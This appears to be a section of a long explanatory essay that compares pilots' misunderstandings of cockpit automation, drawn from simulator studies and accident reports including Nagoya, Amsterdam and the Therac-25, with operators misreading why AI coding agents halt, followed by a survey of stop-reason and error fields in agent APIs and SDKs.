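This case is probably the experiment's closest match to a halted agent. The pilot asked for a descent, and nothing happened because an older setting was still in force. Pressing the approach button again would not have changed that setting. This mistake is also stronger evidence than the takeoff answers, because the pilots made it while flying the simulator.

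In a related mistake, pilots entered new targets but did not activate the mode that would use them. This happened 11 times, nine of them among the trainees. In seven cases, the pilot made all the required entries but activated no mode. In the other four, the pilot used a simple mode to start the aircraft moving towards the target, then typed in the full instructions and forgot to switch modes. Most of these cases involved modes that take their targets from the keyboard but are activated by buttons on the separate panel, and Sarter and Woods suspect that this distance contributed. An operator makes much the same mistake by adding a website to an agent's allowed destinations but leaving network access off.

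Later in the approach, the experimenters cut the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars vanished from the display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at that display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a problem. The operator of a stopped agent can have the same difficulty if they have to notice that new output has stopped appearing.

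### Gaps that experience did not remove

Experienced pilots did much better than trainees on only three tasks. For example, five of the six trainees could not describe how to program a temporary descent to avoid traffic, while none of the experienced pilots had trouble with it. Sarter and Woods report no comparable difference for the aborted takeoff or for leaving approach mode. With only six trainees, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience. Still, the experienced pilots evidently had many of these gaps even after a thousand hours in automated cockpits.

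One reason gaps in pilots' knowledge of the automation persist is that pilots can do their jobs without running into them. In one task, they had to turn onto a specified course soon after takeoff, using either the panel or the keyboard. The panel was a good choice at low altitude because it was faster and let them keep their eyes up. Ninety-three per cent of the experienced pilots chose it, compared with 17% of the trainees. But a pilot who relies on a few familiar methods gets little practice with the rest of the system and few chances to discover a mistaken belief about it.

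Airlines sometimes encourage this. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a certain number of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. Some airlines had a policy against using awkward features. Operators of coding agents can similarly work around a problem by abandoning a halted session and starting a new one. If the new session works, the task gets done without the operator learning why the first one stopped.

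Sarter and Woods call a person *miscalibrated* if they are wrong about how much they know. After the flight, one pilot told them, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots had more problems, and more serious ones, than Sarter and Woods had expected from earlier surveys, which they took as some indication of overconfidence. The evidence is indirect because it compares answers from other studies with the performance of these 20 pilots. A better test would have asked each pilot to state their confidence before answering each question.

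If operators of agents are also miscalibrated, surveys will understate how often they misread a halt, because some will sincerely report repairs that only seemed to work.

Sarter and Woods judged that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Another three knew its modes and when they changed, but could not apply this to the abort. Knowledge that a person can recite but not use when it is needed is called *inert knowledge*. More explanation would have helped the 13, but the other three needed practice in recognising when their knowledge applied. Sarter and Woods therefore recommended training pilots in the situations where they would have to use each fact.

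The same distinction applies to agents. An operator might correctly explain in a quiz that a sandbox and an approval policy are separate layers, then respond to a blocked write by turning off approvals. A message that mentions the sandbox when the write is blocked would help that operator more than another page of documentation.

A later experiment found that surprise also makes it harder for people to use what they know. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes how Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on an aerodynamic stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. When the event was unexpected, pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly. The review attributes this to surprise, a startle response, or both. Startle is presumably a minor factor for someone who returns from lunch to find an agent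 halted, but that person may still fail to connect the halt with something they know.

### How well pilots explain a surprise

In most of these experiments, researchers inferred the pilots' mental models from their actions and answers. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked pilots for explanations directly. They gave questionnaires to 202 airline pilots and could use 178 of the responses. The questionnaires described five events in which the automation was working properly but did something the pilot had not expected. Every pilot explained the same takeoff event and two of the other four.

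The researchers accepted any explanation that gave an accurate cause, even if it did not describe how that cause produced the behaviour. They categorised answers that offered a fix without a cause separately. For each event, the table shows how many pilots gave only acceptable explanations and how many gave no acceptable ones. The rest gave a mixture.

| What the pilot saw | Why it happened | Only acceptable explanations | No acceptable explanation |
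|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshot the localizer after a sharp turn towards it. | The autopilot could not turn tightly enough within its limits. | 83% | 9% |
| The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude. | The autopilot had begun to capture the earlier altitude and ignored new inputs. | 49% | 42% |
| The aircraft flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn. | The autopilot holds the takeoff track up to a certain height. | 48% | 32% |
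| The aircraft stayed on its old heading after a change of runway. | The change had left a gap in the flight plan. | 29% | 58% |
| The aircraft missed the required altitudes during a programmed descent. | The result depended on calculations that the pilot could not see. | 21% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of correct answers as 19% to 86%. Those figures match the numbers of pilots who did well on the descent and takeoff events, so they appear to be counts mistakenly printed as percentages.

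Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the automation. They note that the localizer event was easy because a pilot flying by hand can overshoot for the same reason. Manual flight has no equivalent of an autopilot that doesn't respond to a new altitude because it is still capturing an old one. If this explanation is right, operators of coding agents should do fairly well with halts caused by problems a human programmer could also have, such as a missing package or an expired login. They should do worse with halts caused by a full context window or a cap on turns, which have no obvious counterpart in a person's work.

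With only five events, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from other differences between the events. The two hardest events involved data that the cockpit did not clearly display, so weak feedback could explain part of the result. The instructions also asked pilots to explain events even if they did not apply to the aircraft they currently flew.

Flight hours, rank, years of experience, experience with automation and source of training did not predict how well the pilots did. Only eight pilots said they knew a small or very small amount about aircraft automation, but more than half of those who saw the runway event or the descent event could not give a single acceptable explanation. This is more direct evidence of miscalibration than the earlier comparison, because the ratings and the explanations came from the same group. However, the study does not report whether the pilots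 who rated their knowledge highly were the ones who did badly.

Measures of the pilots' general view of the automation accounted for about 29% of the variation in the number of acceptable explanations they gave. Pilots who considered the Flight Management System more predictable gave better explanations. On the descent event, the hardest of the five, the best answers tended to come from pilots who considered the system both more complex and more predictable.

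The study can't establish that operators should learn to think of automation as complicated but governed by rules, because the relationship could run the other way. A pilot who understands why the aircraft keeps climbing will find it more predictable. An experiment would have to change the pilots' view of the system and then measure whether their explanations improved.

### Noticing, recovering and understanding

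In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) designed an autopilot with features borrowed from several real ones. They used a diagram of it to predict conflicts, then tested whether pilots encountered them.

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens mark the current state and move when something happens. The researchers used one token for the autopilot's state and another for what the pilot knew about it. Both tokens move when the pilot changes a mode, but only the autopilot's token moves when the autopilot changes a mode and the pilot misses it. A later action that requires both tokens in the old state then becomes impossible. The researchers looked for actions blocked in this way, found three such conflicts, and tested ten general aviation pilots on all three in a simulator.

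In the first conflict, the aircraft was flying level close to its maximum speed, and the autopilot started a climb to slow it down. The only notice was the vertical speed shown in red on the main flight display. Eight of the ten pilots missed it, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft.

In the second, the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnected. The cockpit could sound only one alarm at a time, and the speed alarm took priority, so the pilots heard an accurate warning about their speed but no alarm for the disconnection. All ten pilots detected the conflict, but three did not handle it correctly.

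The third conflict resembles a halt. The aircraft was descending when it came close to its maximum speed. One rule required the autopilot to climb. But the pilot had selected an altitude below the aircraft, and another rule made the autopilot level off whenever the selected altitude and the direction of flight disagreed. Together, the two rules stopped the descent. All ten pilots noticed, but only one reported understanding why. Under the autopilot's rules, selecting the descent again would not have helped while the aircraft was still close to its maximum speed.

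The pilots' experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 flight hours, and all of them flew an autopilot that existed only in this experiment, so the percentages are weak evidence about airline crews. An operator using a new harness may be in a fairly similar position to these pilots, though. The third conflict shows how two sensible rules can together cause a stop that almost nobody understands.

A pilot can often recover without understanding what happened. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, observed 12 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with a copilot working for the experimenters. The pilots completed the flight successfully overall but rarely tried to diagnose a disturbance. Nikolic and Sarter attribute this to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and to lack of time. *Flight deck disturbance management*, a later account of the experiment, compared the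 pilots' behaviour with an ideal sequence of steps, which they seldom followed.

Pilots are often right to skip the diagnosis, because restoring a safe flight path comes first and the cause can wait until after landing. Skipping it makes less sense with a halted agent, because there is no comparable emergency and the same constraint will usually still be there on the next run. But only the time pressure is particular to flying. An operator who has plenty of time but a gap in their knowledge may also try things until something works.

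More attention to the display would not necessarily fix this. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois in which 20 pilots flew a 747-400 simulator while researchers tracked their eyes and sometimes artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites results from the experiment, which Sarter and colleagues published in 2007, as evidence that looking at an indication does not ensure that a pilot is aware of it or understands it. The same paper adds that people can be aware of information they did not look at directly. Likewise, an operator who opened the log may not have understood the refusal recorded in it.

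These problems seldom cause accidents. Woods and Sarter found many of them in full simulations with crews, fewer with serious consequences in everyday operations, and a small number that contributed to accidents. They credit much of the difference to the crews' expertise, since experienced pilots usually work around the automation's awkward features. A simulator scenario also packs difficult situations into an hour, so failure rates are much higher than on an ordinary flight.

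### Applying the results to agent operators

All these studies used automation that responds in a fixed way, because otherwise the researchers could not have marked answers right or wrong. A similar test would therefore work for an agent's harness, but less well for the language model inside it.

The operators are different too. Airline pilots get formal training on each type of aircraft they fly and are tested regularly. Many people who supervise coding agents have had no training at all, which suggests that their mental models are no better and perhaps worse. But they usually have more time and less at stake. Neither 16 out of 20 nor any other figure from these experiments is a sound estimate of how often agent operators choose the wrong repair.

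Pilots work with machines that change slowly, an advantage that operators of agents mostly lack. Even so, Sarter and Woods found in their earlier survey and training observations that differences between software versions caused difficulties for crews. Agent harnesses can change much more often, so an operator who has learned exactly what stops an agent may be wrong after the next update.

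## Accident reports in which the correction did not act on the cause

Unlike simulator researchers, accident investigators start from a correction that failed and use recorders, wreckage and manuals to find out what was controlling the machine. In the airline crashes described here, the automation was still running when the crew tried to correct it. The closest match to a halted agent is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that had stopped and was waiting for its operator.

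### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while trying to land at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds almost second by second.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand and accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. The go lever starts a *go-around*, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Thrust increased, and the flight director changed to go-around mode. Thirteen seconds later, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, which entered the same mode and began to raise the nose. The first officer still meant to land and kept pushing the control column forward.

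The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot can also tilt the tailplane itself, known as the stabiliser. In go-around mode, a pilot who pushed hard enough could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but this did not disconnect the autopilot or stop it from tilting the stabiliser the other way. The whole stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, so moving it one degree has much more effect than moving them one degree. The stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit in about 18 seconds.

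| Seconds after the go lever | What the crew did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Engaged both autopilots | The autopilots entered go-around mode and the stabiliser began to tilt. |
| 15, 29 and 34 | Apparently pressed the switch that adjusts the stabiliser | Nothing, because the switch does not work while an autopilot is on. |
| 44 | Disconnected both autopilots | The stabiliser stayed almost at its limit. |
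| 58 | The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward | The aircraft stopped descending and began to climb. |
| 66 | The captain gave up the landing and added thrust | The climb steepened until the aircraft stalled. |

The captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, told the first officer to disengage it, and pointed out the mode twice more. But to leave that mode with the autopilots on, a pilot had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, and pressing the landing mode button selected neither. The Commission infers that the crew pressed only that button, because the mode never changed and the captain later asked about "land mode". This was a gulf of execution, since at least one pilot had read the mode correctly but did not know how to leave it.

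It is less clear why they kept pushing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission offers three possible explanations for the captain's instructions to push: the captain may not have realised that the autopilots were on, may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around, or may have believed from experience on the Boeing 747 that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. The Airbus also let pilots assist the autopilot by pushing or pulling the column while the autopilot was capturing the approach path, so the crew could have learned the habit on that aircraft too. The manual described overpowering the autopilot as protection against a malfunction and warned pilots not to do it when the autopilot was working normally, but gave no criterion for telling the two situations apart.

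Disconnecting the autopilots immediately would have worked. The first officer disconnected them after 44 seconds, which removed the binding constraint but left the stabiliser at an abnormal angle. "I still cannot push it down," the first officer reported. By then the crew also had to return the stabiliser to a normal angle, but they seem not to have known that it had moved. Eight seconds after the disconnection, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further.

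Something similar could happen to an agent. After an operator corrects the permissions on a folder, the earlier access denials remain in the conversation, and the agent may keep avoiding the folder. The operator might then conclude that permissions were not the problem.

### Amsterdam, 2009

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the trouble began with the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. It read minus 8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet.

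The autothrottle uses the height reading from the left altimeter unless that altimeter registers a fault, which it had not. When the aircraft began its descent, the autothrottle therefore entered "retard flare", a mode that normally closes the thrust levers just before touchdown. A pilot can push the levers forward in this mode, but the autothrottle pulls them back when the pilot lets go, much as it would have in the aborted takeoff that Sarter and Woods asked their pilots about.

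The crew knew they had an altimeter problem but didn't know that it affected the thrust. The captain said "radio altimeter" after a false warning about the landing gear, and the third pilot, who was observing a trainee, mentioned the failure again during the approach. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, explains that they were using the right autopilot, which had its own altimeter. Nothing in their training or manuals told them that the autothrottle relied on the left one, so they would have believed they had isolated the fault.

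The display did not reveal the crew's mistake. It showed "RETARD", a label shared by two modes, and in the other mode a pilot can set the levers by hand. The aircraft's behaviour did not reveal the fault at first either. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal approach path, so the crew wanted to lose both height and speed, which requires idle thrust. Dekker notes that the wrong mode did what they expected for about 70 seconds. The first sign of trouble was that the levers did not move forward again when the aircraft had slowed enough, and the crew were going through the landing checklist at the time.

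The stall warning came at 460 feet. One of the pilots, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers slightly more than halfway forward. The captain took control, the first officer apparently let go, and the autothrottle returned the levers to idle in about a second. A pilot disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began, but nobody pushed the levers fully forward until nine seconds after it began. By then the aircraft had stalled and had at most 450 feet of height left, but recovery would have taken 500 to 800 feet.

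As at Nagoya, disconnecting the automation left the aircraft in the state the automation had put it in. But the crew's first correction could have worked. The Dutch Safety Board lists three actions that would have saved the flight if the crew had taken them in time: pressing the go-around button, disconnecting the autothrottle and flying manually, or pushing the levers forward and holding them there. Its simulator tests also showed that immediate full thrust after the stall warning would have been enough. The correction failed because someone had to keep applying it, and the pilots changed over at the same time.

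After the crash, Boeing declined to add a checklist for a wrong altimeter reading, partly because a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. A guide that lists a remedy for each of an agent's stop reasons has the same limitation when the stop reason is misleading.

### Automation the crew did not know about

Unlike the Turkish Airlines crew, who knew they had an autothrottle, the crew of Scandinavian Airlines flight 751 were working against a system they had never heard of. Their MD-81 took off from Stockholm on 27 December 1991 with clear ice on its wings, crashed in a field shortly afterwards and broke into three pieces. All 129 people on board survived, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*.

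The ice had broken loose at lift-off and gone into the engines, where it damaged the fans and made the engines surge, so that the airflow through them repeatedly broke down. The captain reduced thrust on the right engine, but a system called automatic thrust restoration increased engine power without the pilots' knowledge. According to the official findings, quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-81 (MD-81) OY-KHO, Friday 27 December 1991*, this system was unknown within the airline.

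Fear of Landing's *The Christmas Miracle*, an account that draws on the official report, identifies the missed action as reducing the thrust further or shutting down the surging engine. It suggests that the captain might have hesitated because, after a crew shut down the wrong engine in the 1989 Kegworth disaster, pilots had been warned not to act in haste. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) adds that vibration and rapidly changing readings made the instruments hard to read.

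This crash is weaker evidence than the other two of a correction that missed the cause. Investigators treated the airline's de-icing procedures as the main cause, and the crew had no training in recognising or stopping an engine surge. Even a crew that understood thrust restoration might have lost both engines.

The 2018 crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, shows more clearly the effect of a system the crew did not know about. That system, MCAS, was pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Barshi and colleagues point out that it could act only when the wing flaps were up. After the first activation, the captain ordered the flaps partly down again. If they had stayed there, MCAS would not have come back on, and the aircraft could have landed safely. But one of the pilots raised them again, with no discussion in the published transcript. The crew did not know that lowering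 the flaps had removed the binding constraint, so they had no reason to leave them down.

The captain then countered each activation with a switch that reset the stabiliser, which kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without ever mentioning these corrections. The first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A workaround like this depends on the person who knows it. If one operator clears the same halt by hand several times a day without recording how, a colleague who takes over sees only an agent that seems to run well.

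### The Therac-25 and its proceed key

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 involving the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. The operator had to reset the machine completely if it stopped with a "treatment suspend", but could press P to proceed if it stopped with a "treatment pause". The operator could do this up to five times before the machine required a reset.

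In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for an electron beam. The screen showed the corrected treatment, but a timing fault in the software caused the machine to combine settings from both treatments and deliver an enormous overdose. The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54".

The only explanation the operator had was "dose input 2". The manufacturer later explained that this meant a dose either too high or too low, and the dose display indicated that the patient had received far too little. The machine paused often, usually for harmless reasons. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear that the patient was hurt. The operator believed the treatment was incomplete and pressed P, and the machine delivered a second overdose. The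 patient died five months later.

Leaving the machine stopped and checking on the patient would have prevented the second overdose but not the first. Three weeks later, the same operator was treating another patient when the same code appeared. The operator did not press P this time, but the first dose was enough to kill the patient. The hospital's physicist and the operator then repeated the edits until they could reproduce the malfunction, and found that it depended on how fast the operator typed. Leaving the machine stopped could limit the harm, but preventing the malfunction required a repair to the machine.

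In Tyler, someone restarted a machine that should have stayed stopped. The opposite error is to leave a machine stopped when it could safely continue, which can make a cancer patient's treatment late or cause the patient to miss it. The two errors need opposite remedies, but they are easy to confuse at the time because both begin with the same message on the screen.

Suppose one pause in 1,000 follows an overdose and the rest are harmless. An operator who always presses P will be right 99.9% of the time, and every harmless pause will strengthen the habit. Being more careful would not help the operator much if the screen looks the same in both cases. Someone who types "continue" whenever an agent stops can learn the habit the same way, although resuming an agent seldom does such immediate harm.

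### Hindsight and selection

Investigators can describe what a machine did much better than what its pilots believed. The flight recorder on the Turkish Airlines aircraft stored about 1,100 kinds of data, so there is little doubt about when the levers moved. But both pilots at Nagoya and all three at Amsterdam died, so investigators had to infer their thoughts from their actions and a few recorded words. The Japanese investigators could not even establish who had switched on the autopilots.

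Dekker accepts this limit, writing that the data "always underdetermine" an explanation of why people acted as they did. In the Amsterdam crash, for example, the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the captain should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because the airline's rules required it when the aircraft was not yet ready to land. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the crew had rushed the approach and argued that the signs available to them suggested they could safely continue. Both conclusions can be true, since a crew can break a rule for reasons that seem good at the time, but they would lead an airline to different remedies. Aviation Week's *Turkish Airlines challenges Dutch inquiry into fatal 737 crash* reported that the airline had its own reservations about the findings on the failed recovery from the stall.

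Hindsight also affects judgments about what would have worked. A reader who knows that the stabiliser was moving at Nagoya finds it obvious that the crew should have disconnected the autopilots, but the crew had to choose that action from several within a few seconds, with the runway in sight. A list of missed opportunities can still help identify what was driving the machine, but it shows little about how difficult the choice was.

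The reports are also a selective sample, because investigators write at length about disasters and much less about flights on which the crew pressed the right button. Before the conflict at Nagoya, Airbus aircraft had three similar serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In each, a pilot's inputs on the column opposed the automatic system and the stabiliser ended up badly out of position. Nobody knows how many other such conflicts went unreported, so these four cases do not show how often one ends in a crash.

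The best-known tally also can't show how often human intervention helps, because it covers only mishaps. Woods and Sarter cite analyses in which breakdowns in human performance contributed to about 70% or 75% of aviation mishaps. They complain that some people take this as evidence that human error is the problem, and respond by removing people from the system, retraining them or dictating their every action.

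Suppose crews deal with 1,000 automation problems, resolve 990 of them, and have accidents in the other ten. If crew errors contributed to seven of those accidents, crew error would be a factor in 70% of the accidents, even though the crews handled 99% of the problems successfully. Similarly, a tally of failed agent runs could make operators look like the main cause of failure because it leaves out every run they rescued.

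### Operator, machine or coordination

Woods and Sarter regard accidents like these as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. They argue that we should judge the two as a single team rather than blame either the operator or the automation. At Amsterdam, the autothrottle was carrying out a landing while the autopilot was still following the approach path, and the crew thought both were following the path. Every part of the system except the altimeter was working as its designers intended.

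A pilot can ask a colleague what they are doing, but the autothrottle displayed only the word "RETARD". *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) discusses a description of some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong", and argues that designers can't rule out every error but can at least make sure that powerful automation is not silent. A halted agent can usually no longer do harm, so silence is the part of this description that still applies to it.

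Coordination is a better description than blame, but it fits almost any accident that involves a person and a machine, and it doesn't tell anyone what to change. The but-for test is more specific. At Nagoya, the crew would probably have landed safely if they had disconnected the autopilots at once, or if a hard push on the column had disconnected them automatically. Both failures were therefore probably necessary for the crash, and neither excuses the other.

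The same test applies to organisations. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists 12 factors in the Nagoya crash, only some of which concern what the pilots did. One is that the aircraft lacked a modification that would have made the autopilots disconnect under a hard push. Airbus had classed the modification as recommended, not mandatory. China Airlines received the notice nine months before the crash and judged the modification not urgent. The airline decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, but none needed repair before the crash.

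## What current agent software tells an operator about a halt

The Therac-25 operator had only "dose input 2" to explain Malfunction 54. The companies that make agent software publish long reference manuals on how and why their agents stop. These manuals are good evidence of the most an operator could know about a halt, since even a diligent operator can't use a signal the software never produces.

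An agent's signals about a halt are not evidence that operators read or understand them. Even the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator often could not name both takeoff labels. Most of an agent's signals also go to a program a developer wrote around the agent. That program may pass all of them on to the operator, or only the agent's last message.

### Seven stop reasons

Programs use Claude by sending requests to Anthropic's API. Every successful response includes a `stop_reason` field. Anthropic documents seven values for this field and recommends an action for each.

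| Value | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | Claude finished its response. | Use the response. |
| `max_tokens` | The response reached the request's length limit. | Raise the limit or ask Claude to continue. |
| `stop_sequence` | Claude wrote a phrase that the developer had chosen as a stop signal. | Check which phrase it was. |
| `tool_use` | Claude is requesting a tool. | Run the tool and return the result. |
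| `pause_turn` | Claude was using tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, and reached the limit on passes through that loop (ten by default). | Send the response back so that Claude can continue. |
| `refusal` | Claude declined to respond. | Read the details and retry on another model. |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The response filled the context window. | Treat the response as incomplete. |

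In a healthy run, most responses end with `tool_use` and the last one ends with `end_turn`. Several other values indicate halts that look the same on screen but need different fixes.

An answer breaks off in the same way whether it has reached the length limit or filled the context window. Suppose a conversation takes up 190,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and the developer has capped each response at 8,000. A long answer breaks off at 8,000 tokens with the stop reason `max_tokens`. If the developer raises the cap to 20,000 and repeats the request, the answer gets only 2,000 tokens further before the window is full, and the stop reason changes to `model_context_window_exceeded`. Raising the cap again would not help, because the conversation has to be shortened. Asking Claude to continue would not have avoided the problem either, since the first 8,000 tokens would still take up space.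 Asking it to continue also doesn't work when the cap cuts off a tool call, and the developer has to repeat the request with a higher cap.

An agent that goes quiet may or may not need a new message to continue. After a `pause_turn`, the developer sends the response back unchanged, with no new message, and Claude carries on. But Claude sometimes returns an empty response with `end_turn`. Sending that back achieves nothing because Claude has already ended its turn, so the developer has to add a new message, such as "Please continue".

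Anthropic regards sending Claude a message asking it to continue as a last resort. A common cause of empty responses is a program that inserts text after each tool result. Claude follows the pattern and ends its turn so that the user can speak. Asking it to continue restarts the agent but doesn't fix the program, so the agent may well stop again.

To resume a paused turn in which Claude was using a container (an isolated workspace on the server), the developer has to send the container's ID with the next request. Otherwise, Claude resumes in a new container without the files from earlier in the turn.

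A rate limit never appears in `stop_reason`, because only successful responses have that field. The API returns an error with status code 429 instead. An operator who looks up the latest `stop_reason` will find the value from the response before the failure, which is probably `tool_use` and is unrelated to the halt. The error codes are more helpful because they distinguish an account that has used up its quota (429, which Anthropic labels `rate_limit`) from servers that are at capacity (529, labeled `overloaded`).

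Other error labels are less specific. For example, `cloud_credential_error` usually means that a sign-in to Amazon's or Google's cloud has expired, but a credential service that is briefly unreachable produces the same label. The operator needs to sign in again in the first case and wait in the second, but can't tell from the label which case applies.

Unlike a rate limit, a refusal arrives as a successful response, and an accompanying field gives the policy category. The usual remedy is to retry on another model, but Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt if the category is `reasoning_extraction`. A program that checks only `stop_reason` doesn't have the information needed to choose between these remedies.

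### Results with two different reasons

Many developers use Anthropic's Agent SDK instead of writing the agent's loop themselves. The SDK runs Claude Code's loop inside their own program and returns a result message at the end. This message also has a `stop_reason`, but it describes the model's last response rather than the whole run. The `subtype` field gives the type of result.

Suppose a developer allows three turns, and in the third Claude asks to run the tests. The harness runs them, then stops the agent because it has used its three turns. The result's `subtype` is `error_max_turns`, and its `stop_reason` is `tool_use`. Both are accurate, since the model stopped writing in order to call a tool. But an operator who reads only `stop_reason` will start looking for a broken tool. Anthropic notes in an older version of its guide that `stop_reason` can also be `end_turn`, which would suggest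 that the agent had finished. The same mismatch occurs when a run reaches its spending cap.

The newest documentation still describes this behaviour, but the advice on which field to read has changed. The older guide recommended `stop_reason` for detecting refusals, token limits and "other termination conditions". Anthropic now calls `subtype` the primary way to check how a run ended, but its current Python reference advises developers to tell failures apart by checking `stop_reason` first, then `terminal_reason`, then `subtype`.

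The table shows why the advice is hard to keep simple.

| How the run ended | `subtype` | `stop_reason` | `terminal_reason` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude finished normally. | `success` | `end_turn` | `completed` |
| Claude refused. | Usually `success` | `refusal` | Can be `completed` or `api_error` |
| The final request failed with an API error. | `success` | Varies | `api_error` |
| The agent reached its turn cap. | `error_max_turns` | The last response's value, such as `tool_use` | `max_turns` |
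| The session crashed. | `error_during_execution` | Empty | Empty |

No single column separates all five endings. The recommended order works if the reader checks `stop_reason` only for a refusal and otherwise moves on to `terminal_reason`. A reader who stops at the first non-empty field will get `tool_use` again.

The result subtype "success" can also mislead an operator. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, in a version from September 2026, defines it as Claude finishing the task normally. The document's sample program prints "Done:" before the text of any result with that subtype, so if Claude refused the task, the program would print "Done:" before the refusal. An operator can catch this by checking a separate field, `is_error`, which is true for refusals and API errors.

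Even that check misses prompts blocked by *hooks*, scripts that developers can attach to fixed points in the loop. Anthropic explains that when a hook blocks a prompt before Claude receives it, the result is a success with `is_error` set to false, zero turns and no `terminal_reason`. Only the text of the result shows that a hook was responsible.

Conversely, a run can end in an error even though the work is complete. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent takes three turns to find a bug, fix it and rerun the tests, and a fourth to report that they pass. According to the September version, the turn cap counted only turns with tool calls, so a cap of three would have been enough. Anthropic now tells developers to allow one more turn for the final report. Under the current rule, a cap of three ends this run with `error_max_turns` even though the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The operator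 needs to read the changed files before deciding whether to run the agent again.

The spending cap is approximate as well. Claude Code can count the cost of a response only after it arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. A final bill slightly over the cap doesn't mean the cap failed.

The most useful field for halts that happened long before the end of a run may be `permission_denials`, a list of refused tool calls that Anthropic includes in both successful and error results. If a permission rule blocked an agent in turn 8 and the budget ran out in turn 66, the list should still contain the blocked call. It would presumably be empty for the sqlparse agent, because the harness allowed that command and the operating system refused it.

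Some failures give an operator almost no information. If the Claude Code process exits without delivering an error result, a Python developer gets an error with a line labelled as the process's error output, but Anthropic warns that this line is always the same fixed text. The developer can see the real output only if they had already set up a function to capture it. If the code that supplies the prompts fails, the developer's program may stop receiving messages, with no error except a line in the log.

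### What other vendors report

AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine stop reasons for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies. Five match Anthropic's, and the other four are `guardrail_intervened`, `content_filtered`, `malformed_model_output` and `malformed_tool_use`. The list has no `refusal` or `pause_turn`. A developer who moves a program from Anthropic's API to Bedrock and keeps checking only for `refusal` could therefore miss a safety stop.

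AWS lists these values without defining them. Strands Agents, which has similar values, describes one as a guardrail policy stopping generation and the other as safety mechanisms filtering content. An operator could plausibly treat them as synonyms, even though a guardrail on Bedrock is a policy that the customer configures and that the customer's own administrator can inspect after a guardrail stop.

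Strands Agents avoids the mismatch in Anthropic's SDK by reporting the loop's limits in the same field as the model's stop reasons. A run that reaches its turn cap gets the value `limitTurns`, even if the model had just asked for a tool. Strands also separates `maxTokens`, the model provider's cap on a single call, from `limitOutputTokens` and `limitTotalTokens`, which the developer sets for the loop. An operator who sees `limitOutputTokens` can tell that raising the per-call cap won't help.

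This seems the better design for an operator who reads only one field. But the Strands Agents documentation describes the field as the stop reason "from the final model response", which isn't true of `limitTurns`. A developer who took that literally might look for the loop's limits somewhere else.

With OpenAI's Codex, the operator has to work out whether the sandbox or the approval policy caused a halt. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent's default mode for local work lets it edit files in its workspace and has it ask before going outside. If the agent needs to change a file in a second project but the operator has turned off approval prompts, the edit fails without a prompt, as it would in a read-only sandbox.

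The narrow fix is to add the second project's folder as a *writable root*, which lets the agent write there and leaves the rest of the sandbox in force. Codex's "full access" setting would also work, but it removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

Even in a writable workspace, Codex keeps some folders read-only by default, including `.git`, which stores the project's version history. An agent may therefore edit every source file but fail to commit the changes. An operator who sees the edited files could reasonably rule out file permissions and start investigating Git.

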